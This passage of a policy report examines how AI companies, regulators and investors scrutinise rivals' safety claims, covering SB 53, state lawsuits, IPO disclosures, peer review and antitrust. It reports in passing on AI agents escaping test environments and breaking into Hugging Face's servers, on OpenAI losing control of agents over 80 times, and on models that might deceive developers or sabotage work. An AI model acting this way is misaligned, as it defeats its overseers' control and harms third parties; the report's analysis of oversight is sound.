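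Other documents were mainly about money. Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017, for example, covered whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company and what he might earn. They help explain how OpenAI's structure changed, but they would be little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on its models.

### When a case ends before anyone sees the documents

xAI had less success when it sued OpenAI itself. It alleged that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal trade secrets. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge didn't let it try again. She found that it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees (Law360's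 *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

A US plaintiff can normally demand the other side's documents only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. A company that needs a competitor's files to show suspected wrongdoing may therefore never see them. At the National Advertising Division, by contrast, the challenger only has to raise a reasonable doubt before the advertiser must produce its evidence.

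A more basic obstacle to suing over safety is that a plaintiff has to show that it has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury of its own. If OpenAI skipped a test for bioweapons risk, the public would be in danger, but Anthropic would struggle to show what it had lost. Anthropic would have a better case if OpenAI had advertised that it ran the test and customers had switched because of the advertisement. It could then sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising.

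The National Advertising Division has reviewed claims about AI products. In 2025 it examined Apple's claims about when its AI features would be available and Microsoft's claims about how much its Copilot assistant improved productivity. The division opened both cases through its own monitoring, and neither was about safety. A claim like "our model passed every test for dangerous cyber abilities" would suit the process well, unless the division found it too technical.

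### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The law targets catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

Developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments for new models and disclose whether any outside evaluators took part. They can do this in their system cards, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. They must also report on the risks of using models internally, normally every three months, but only to the state, so the law doesn't help competitors learn about those risks.

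SB 53 bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models or about how it manages that risk, so the ban wouldn't stop a company from lying about a competitor. Before the bill passed, legislators weakened the ban by adding an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also removed a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check the developers' compliance with their own rules, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

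The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it (PolicyRisk's *SB 53*). OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. The penalty alone would hardly worry the company, but an official finding that it had misled the public about safety might.

### Reporting an incident to the state

The same law lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The form covers the date, a short statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

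Developers must report incidents with their own models within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Outside reports could help most when a developer fails to notice an incident and so can't report it.

But under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the office must review reports "submitted by frontier developers" and may choose whether to review those from the public. A competing lab might argue that it is also a frontier developer, so the office must review its report about a rival's model. The wording permits that reading, although the legislature was probably thinking of developers' reports about themselves.

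The definition of an incident also limits what a competitor could report. It doesn't cover a missing system card. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, so an agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone might fall outside those categories.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so nobody outside the government can tell whether one AI company has ever reported another. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Because a confidential report brings no customers or publicity, a company has little reason to file a false one to embarrass a competitor, or to spend money preparing a true one.

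### The Midas Project's accusation

A watchdog group, not a competitor, brought what may have been the first public test of SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required at that level, such as protection against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

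OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing long tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

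The group had worked from OpenAI's published framework, its report on GPT-5.3-Codex and Altman's statement. Anthropic, whose coding models competed directly with GPT-5.3-Codex, could have done the same. But Anthropic would have had to consider how well its own framework would stand up to an equally close reading.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, so a complainant may never learn whether anyone has looked at the evidence. If the office took the case, the result would depend largely on how it read an unclear sentence that OpenAI itself wrote. That gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although a company that publicly disputes its own wording may look worse than one that wrote a clear rule and followed it.

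### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, doesn't let a competitor sue. Like California's SB 53, it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to giving a competitor a formal role. It lets a "downstream provider", a company that builds somebody else's model into its own product, complain to the EU's AI Office about the model's developer. The complaint must set out the facts, identify the relevant rules and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. It can include evidence the company has gathered itself.

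Such a company may well compete with the developer. Suppose a software firm sells a coding assistant that runs on an American lab's model, while the lab sells its own. The firm sees how the model behaves with thousands of real customers, so it may notice failures that a tester with a few hundred prompts would miss. But its product depends on the lab, so it could hesitate to accuse a supplier that might raise its prices or close its account. A rival lab that builds nothing on the developer's model doesn't have this right.

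The Act also allows much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.2 billion.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while knowingly running them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

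The suit revealed that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A competitor could not easily have found the total because it was in OpenAI's own records.

Even the state had trouble getting those records after it served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A competitor cannot issue subpoenas before it sues, so it could expect to get far less.

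The state brought the case under two older laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, which normally means interference with a right that a whole community shares. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That figure is far below SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the penalty for one defendant could reach $250 million.

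A competitor can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if it lost money or property because of the conduct, and it can't collect these penalties.

The complaint's introduction names no competing lab and gives no sign that one helped. It credits Hugging Face with alerting OpenAI to the attack, mentions "third parties" who found similar attacks, and quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees. Hugging Face is an AI company, but it took part as a victim.

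Journalists had also drawn officials' attention to the case. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in several other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack, citing news reports, including one from Reuters. The attorneys general objected that OpenAI had switched off filters that normally stop its models from attempting risky cyber activity and had then failed to check that the test environment was sealed.

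Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and its attorney general called the case the first of its kind by any state. The state accused them of concealing ChatGPT's risks, suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing the product to children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). States can sue on behalf of the public, so they avoid the problem Anthropic would face if it sued over a danger to everyone.

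### What a company must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the US must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks of the investment. The prospectus is part of a registration statement that the company files with the SEC. If the statement leaves out an important fact that the company had to disclose, or one that investors needed in order not to be misled, buyers can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933.

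Investors suing over a misleading registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, everyone who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares, though these defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A director who might have to pay personally has good reason to ask whether the statement's safety section is complete.

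Two of the three companies that were heading for the stock market in the summer have now listed. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced its public registration statement on 26 October, and its shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). When OpenAI filed its confidential draft in June, Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year" (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report*). By September he was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Brockman said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Competitors and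 investors can't read OpenAI's filing until the company makes it public.

Anthropic's figures illustrate how a Section 11 claim works. A first-day price of $97 implies an offer price of about $83. If an investor paid $97 and sued after the share fell to $60 following news of a hidden safety failure, she would have lost $37 a share. She could recover at most about $23 of that, because the law measures her loss from no higher than the offer price. Anthropic would owe less if it could show that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, had caused part of the drop.

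### What the prospectuses contained

Anthropic's IPO filing listed among its risks the company's conflict with the Trump administration and AI systems that act on their own (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026)). Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so a long list doesn't prove that a company is being candid. An investor may find it hard to tell which risks worry its leaders.

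In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the whole S-1 filing and thought it played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated AI alignment mostly as a routine problem. In his reading, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to help build better AI.

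The filing was more useful on governance. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic's founders, who hold a special share, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust will gain control only after enough founders have left. When Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised this arrangement in June, he could say only that it was untested. Four months later, securities law had required Anthropic to disclose the terms in a document its directors could be sued over, so critics no longer had to guess at them.

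Anyone, including a competitor, can write to the SEC about what a company's prospectus leaves out. Four days after SpaceX's listing, a shareholder group called SOC Investment Group wrote to the agency that SpaceX had failed to mention the departure of xAI co-founders after it took over the lab in February (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)). The prospectus did warn that agencies around the world were investigating social media and AI, and that SpaceX could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's products, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*.

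### Why SpaceX's investors may find it hard to sue

Investors can sue under Section 11 only if they can show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. This is easy at first, because insiders normally promise not to sell their older, unregistered shares for 180 days. Once those shares reach the market, they mix with the new ones, and a buyer can't show which kind she owns.

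SpaceX planned to let holders of the older shares sell sooner. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board, describes the terms in the draft prospectus of 3 June. Many insiders could sell up to 20% of their shares shortly after the second-quarter results, and another 10% if the price had risen enough. A further 7% would become available for sale on each of five dates between the 70th and the 135th day, and 28% more after the next quarter's results, bringing the total to 93%. Musk had to wait 366 days. The council, whose members manage trillions of dollars in pension and other funds, warned that untraceable shares would reach the market within two or three months.

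The draft also barred shareholders from suing as a group and sent their claims to a Texas business court or to arbitration. An investor would need to own 3% of the company to sue the directors on its behalf, a stake worth $52.5 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was reportedly seeking.

Investors couldn't easily vote for better safety practices either. Musk controlled 85% of the votes before the offering, and the draft gave the class of shares he dominated the right to elect a majority of the board. If a competitor persuaded SpaceX's new shareholders that xAI was reckless, most of them could do little except sell.

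### The letter to SpaceX's investors

In May 2026, before SpaceX published its prospectus, two former OpenAI employees and a group of AI safety non-profits, including the new Guidelight AI Standards, wrote to SpaceX's prospective investors about xAI. According to a WIRED article carried by Encode, they argued that xAI's poor safety record created "unpriced risks", meaning dangers that investors had not factored into the price they would pay.

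This wasn't strictly an attack by a rival, because the two had left OpenAI. But readers had some reason to ask about their ties to it, particularly whether they still owned OpenAI shares, which might gain value from xAI's troubles. The non-profits had no competing model to sell.

The writers chose their audience well, because a pension fund deciding whether to put $500 million into SpaceX can ask for answers first, while a reader of X who learns that Grok has weak safeguards can stop using it. To address investors, they also had to explain xAI's safety record in terms of lawsuits, fines and lost markets, which are easier to check than a general charge of recklessness.

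SpaceX still raised the full $75 billion it had reportedly sought. The price can't show whether investors ignored the letter or read it and decided that xAI was too small a part of a rocket and satellite company to matter.

### Short sellers arrive

Before these listings, a critic who thought Anthropic or xAI was hiding a safety failure had no practical way to bet on it. Now she can short Anthropic's shares, or those of xAI's owner, and publish what she has found. Andrew Left's conviction gives her a reason to describe her own trades carefully, but she can still publish. A listed company's executives also have to be more careful, since investors can sue over misleading public statements about safety as well as over the prospectus.

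Anthropic is a better target for short sellers than SpaceX. Most of SpaceX's value may depend on rockets and satellites, so a scandal at xAI would move its share price less. Anthropic sells little except AI, and customers buy it partly because they trust the company on safety. Short sellers can't target OpenAI until it lists.

Investors care about safety only as far as it affects their shares' value. Suppose an AI agent does $1 billion of damage to strangers, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million in fines and settlements. If the developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a $10 million loss is too small to interest a short seller, and the developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that the prospectus didn't have to mention it.

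## What rules would make criticism between rivals more dependable?

In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that AI companies examine each other's models before release. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and each would give its competitors a week or two of early access to a new model. The government would act only if a company did nothing about a flagged problem. That way "competitors can keep each other honest", Musk told The Economist, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026).

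Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI had called a year earlier for labs to test each other's models, as Zeff reported, but the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 covered only models already on sale. A reviewer who finds a jailbreak before release gives the developer time to fix it before criminals can use it. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, that may be the last chance to fix it, because the developer can't recall the copies.

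### What Musk's plan leaves open

"Early access" could mean an ordinary API account, a version of the model without its filters, or access to the developer's test records as well. Even two weeks with an account wouldn't reveal which tests the developer had run, and it would come too late to catch failures during development. For example, one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that month was still in testing.

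Musk didn't say which models would need a review or how bad a fault would have to be. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the previous month. If each released one model a month and spent two weeks reviewing each of the others', every company would have six weeks of reviewing to do each month, so they would need a threshold for which models to review.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A competitor with two weeks' access could use the model's answers to train its own, or move up a launch to spoil the other company's announcement. It might also profit from objecting. OpenAI earned about $110 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If an objection delayed a release by two weeks and shifted 2% of OpenAI's revenue over that period to the company that objected, that company would gain about $31 million. The same incentive is behind many of the drug companies' petitions to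 the FDA.

The opposite danger is that nobody objects. Rivals may prefer to be lenient because a company that criticises a competitor's model will soon have its own model reviewed by that competitor.

Musk's plan also has no good way to settle disputes. He argued that officials who lack deep technical understanding would struggle to judge whether a model should be released. But if a reviewer calls a fault serious and the developer insists the fault is fixed, those same officials would have to decide who is right.

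No other large lab appears to have publicly accepted the plan, and by early December no company had announced that it was sharing unreleased models with competitors. Musk may have meant peer review only as a stopgap, since he called the regular calls the "most immediate" step. In the same interview he endorsed a more formal body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed, according to the summary published with the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

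### A neutral body between the companies

On 14 July, Hassabis published a plan for a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that would test models before release. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but the reviews could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Hassabis based the proposal on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision.

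According to a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術*, the proposed body would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would write testing procedures and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on dangers to national security. It would encourage companies to publish detailed model cards, vet key staff and protect their systems against intruders.

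Competitors praised the plan. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called it "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The competitors agreed less about how much power the testers should have. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release, while Altman wanted an international forum.

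The analysts quoted by 葉 were more doubtful. One thought self-regulation couldn't work because companies must put their shareholders first, and another warned that member companies tend to dominate the working groups that write the standards. A third was more hopeful than the other two and preferred a different model, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other power companies, so it is the closest working example of what Musk proposed. But most American power companies then had local monopolies, so an engineer who helped another company's plant run safely wasn't helping it take customers from her employer.

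The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make examiners more independent of the labs by creating licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill because it would create a market for verification outside the labs, which insurers could eventually rely on too. They argue that without such organizations, no independent institution would have discovered that summer's break-ins if the companies had kept quiet. This argument fits Anthropic's break-ins well, but it is too strong for OpenAI's attack, which Hugging Face noticed.

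A verifier can also become too close to its customers. It might let them decide when to go public, as Irregular does. A licence would help if the verifier could lose it for keeping quiet about a serious failure.

In November Amodei suggested going further. His proposed principles for legislation include "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These evaluators could see the training runs and internal agents that a competitor can't. A company that suspected a problem at a rival could tell them where to look without seeing what they found.

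### Sharing warnings in private

Companies already exchange some warnings without any of these bodies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They don't share unreleased models there, and xAI isn't a member, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also held separate talks. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI representatives later told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with other companies, including Anthropic and Google, and that independent auditors should check the labs' progress if the government wouldn't regulate them (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

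Unlike a public attack, a private warning doesn't reveal a weakness to criminals, and it lets the company fix the problem without first having to defend itself. But customers and regulators learn nothing from it, so they can't tell whether the companies are fixing problems or agreeing to keep quiet about them.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

US antitrust law restricts public attacks between competitors less than private cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that criticises a competitor on its own has made no agreement, but two companies that discuss a problem and decide together how to respond may have made one.

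Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks the hardest case is an agreement to pause, because a court could see it as restricting output. Other kinds of cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing news of incidents, don't require anyone to produce less. These may still worry a cautious company's lawyers, particularly if they involve unreleased models.

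On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

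Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Claims Journal cited someone familiar with the bill as saying that it had been added to the annual defence bill, though any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing that year.

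FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". In October the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

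A standards body run by the largest labs could set requirements that smaller companies would struggle to afford. If it required $10 million of testing for each model, OpenAI could pay for one model's tests with about two hours' revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $30 million would have to spend a third of it. The testing might be worth the money, but companies that gain from the start-up's absence shouldn't decide whether to require it.

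A safety motive does not make an agreement lawful. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI companies that agree to slow down for safety's sake (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected the argument. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted antitrust agencies to explain what companies may do.

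That seems the better approach for exchanges of safety information. A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a planned arrangement. Felstead notes that the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and that Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so Ferguson may be more open to new guidance than to an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies already have more room to work together than the argument over a waiver suggests.

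Any guidance should protect the right to criticise. An agreement between companies to raise safety concerns in private first could easily become an agreement never to raise them in public. In the 1970s, the FTC objected to trade associations' bans on disparaging competitors, and it would have good reason to object to an agreement like this too.

### How airlines handle safety

Lehane cited the airlines as a precedent for cooperation between competitors, but he gave no details. Airlines compete on price and comfort, yet rarely advertise that a competitor's planes are more likely to crash. Such an advertisement could put people off flying altogether. Airlines also fly many of the same aircraft models, so a fault one airline finds may be in the others' planes too.

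Airlines and aviation workers share information about mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes names before it passes reports on. The FAA generally won't fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation they report within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. Airlines also pool flight data in a programme that the non-profit MITRE runs for the FAA.

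After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the airline and the FAA. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical experts, but the board doesn't let their lawyers take part. The board alone decides the probable cause. It publishes its findings, and federal law keeps its report out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI labs might ease the fear of liability that may have stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other again.

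AI companies have copied aviation's confidential sharing but not its independent investigators. Investigators matter more for AI than for aviation, because an airline can't hide a crash, while an AI company may be the only one that knows its agent broke into somebody's server. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, also pointed to a difference in attitudes: "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

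### Seven rules for accusers and accused

Aviation shows what a mature system could look like, but AI companies will keep attacking each other in the meantime. Seven rules could make their accusations more useful. Some need a neutral reviewer with legal powers, but companies could adopt others immediately.

An AI company that publicly accuses a rival should disclose what it stands to gain. Andrew Left's readers would have judged his stock advice differently if they had known how soon he planned to sell. The company should say if it is bidding for the same contract as the rival, or if its own safety framework lets it weaken safeguards when a competitor's are poor. Companies could get around this rule by paying a friendly non-profit to make the accusation, so accusers should also disclose who funded their work, as the FDA already asks petitioners to do.

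**A lab that accuses a rival should attach evidence.** Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 were more useful than its claims about distillation because other people could try similar attacks. But an accuser could still publish only the worst 20 of its 1,000 results, or publish a jailbreak that criminals can copy. It should therefore report how many attempts it made and under what settings, and share any dangerous details only with the reviewer and the developer.

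**An accuser should give its rival private notice and a deadline before going public.** Google's Project Zero gives software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, but an AI company may replace its model sooner than that, so two to four weeks would often make more sense. The accused company could use the time to offer a truce like the one between Microsoft and Google. Requiring the accuser to send the reviewer a copy of the notice on the first day would keep the two companies from hiding the problem. The accuser shouldn't have to wait if people are in immediate danger.

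**The accused developer should have to prove its own claims.** The National Advertising Division already requires this of advertisers. A rival could abuse such a rule to try to obtain trade secrets. The reviewer could prevent this by requiring proof only for promises the developer has published and showing the records only to approved outside experts, much as the Government Accountability Office does with bid protests. Developers might respond by promising less, so the law would have to set a minimum that every safety framework must cover.

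**The reviewer should decide quickly.** GAO decides bid protests within 100 days, while Foundem waited more than seven years for the European Commission to fine Google. Faster decisions will bring more mistakes, and a company could flood the reviewer with complaints just before a competitor's launch. As with generic drug approvals since 2007, a complaint alone shouldn't delay a release, but the reviewer should be able to order a delay if it finds a serious danger.

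**Baseless complaints should carry a penalty.** Drug companies kept filing weak petitions because they risked so little. But an accused company could threaten to seek a penalty whenever someone complained, so GAO's idea of penalising only baseless or defective complaints is better than penalising every complaint that fails. The reviewer could impose a heavier penalty when the accuser knew its evidence was false.

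Labs could promise not to punish researchers for accurate criticism of other companies, provided they don't reveal confidential information. Boaz Barak hesitated before criticising a competitor, and other researchers may too. California's SB 53 added protections for employees who raise safety concerns, as Last Week in AI noted while it was still a bill, but whistleblower laws mainly help people who report their own employer. If labs made this promise, a company might encourage its staff to make attacks it didn't want to make in its own name, so researchers should say whether their employer asked for or approved the criticism.

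### A suspected broken promise

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell coding models to the same banks. Birch promises in its safety framework that before it releases any model with strong hacking abilities, it will test whether the model sabotages users' work. Birch releases such a model, and Alder's researchers find no mention of the test in the system card.

Birch may have skipped the test, or run it and left it out of the card. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies skip a promised test in 200 of every 1,000 releases and never mention the skipped test in their cards. In the other 800 releases they run the test, but they leave it out of the card in 120 of them. The test is then missing from 320 cards, and it was skipped in 200 of those cases, so the chance that Birch skipped it is about 63%. That is a good reason to ask Birch about the test, but not enough evidence to announce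 that Birch broke its promise.

Alder could ask Birch directly, but Birch might not answer even if it had done everything right, because it doesn't want to show a competitor its test records. If companies that ran the test ignore half of such questions, and companies that skipped it ignore all of them, then 60 companies that ran the test and 200 that skipped it stay silent, so Birch's silence would raise the chance that it skipped the test only to 77%.

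If a neutral reviewer asks instead, and promises to keep the records from Alder, a company that ran the test has little reason to refuse. Perhaps only 5% of the 120 such companies would fail to produce a dated record, because they had lost it or never kept one properly. Only six of the 206 companies that failed to produce a record would then be innocent, so such a failure would raise the chance that Birch never ran the test to 97%. The reviewer learns much more than Alder from the same question because Birch has fewer innocent reasons not to answer. This assumes that nobody forges the records, which the reviewer would have to check by questioning staff and comparing several logs.

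Under the seven rules, Alder would write to Birch and the reviewer on the same day. It would quote the promise, attach the system card and say that it competes with Birch for the banks' business. It would allege only that the card doesn't report the test. Birch would have ten working days to send the reviewer the record of the test, including when it ran, who saw the results and who approved the release.

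If the record predates the release, the reviewer would close the case and ask Birch to add the result to its card. Alder would face no penalty, because the result was in fact missing from the card. If Birch argues that the promise didn't apply to this model, as OpenAI argued about GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would decide what the promise meant and tell Birch to clarify the wording.

If Birch had never run the test, it would have to run it immediately, and the reviewer would decide whether the model was dangerous enough to restrict in the meantime. The reviewer would send its findings to California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, and publish a short finding that anyone could quote in full. Alder would gain from being right because it could quote the finding in its advertisements. To keep Alder from using the process only against Birch, the reviewer could ask every other developer of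 a similar model for the same record, starting with Alder.

No such reviewer exists yet. Alder could still declare its interest, send Birch its evidence and wait two weeks before publishing, but Birch would be free to ignore the evidence.
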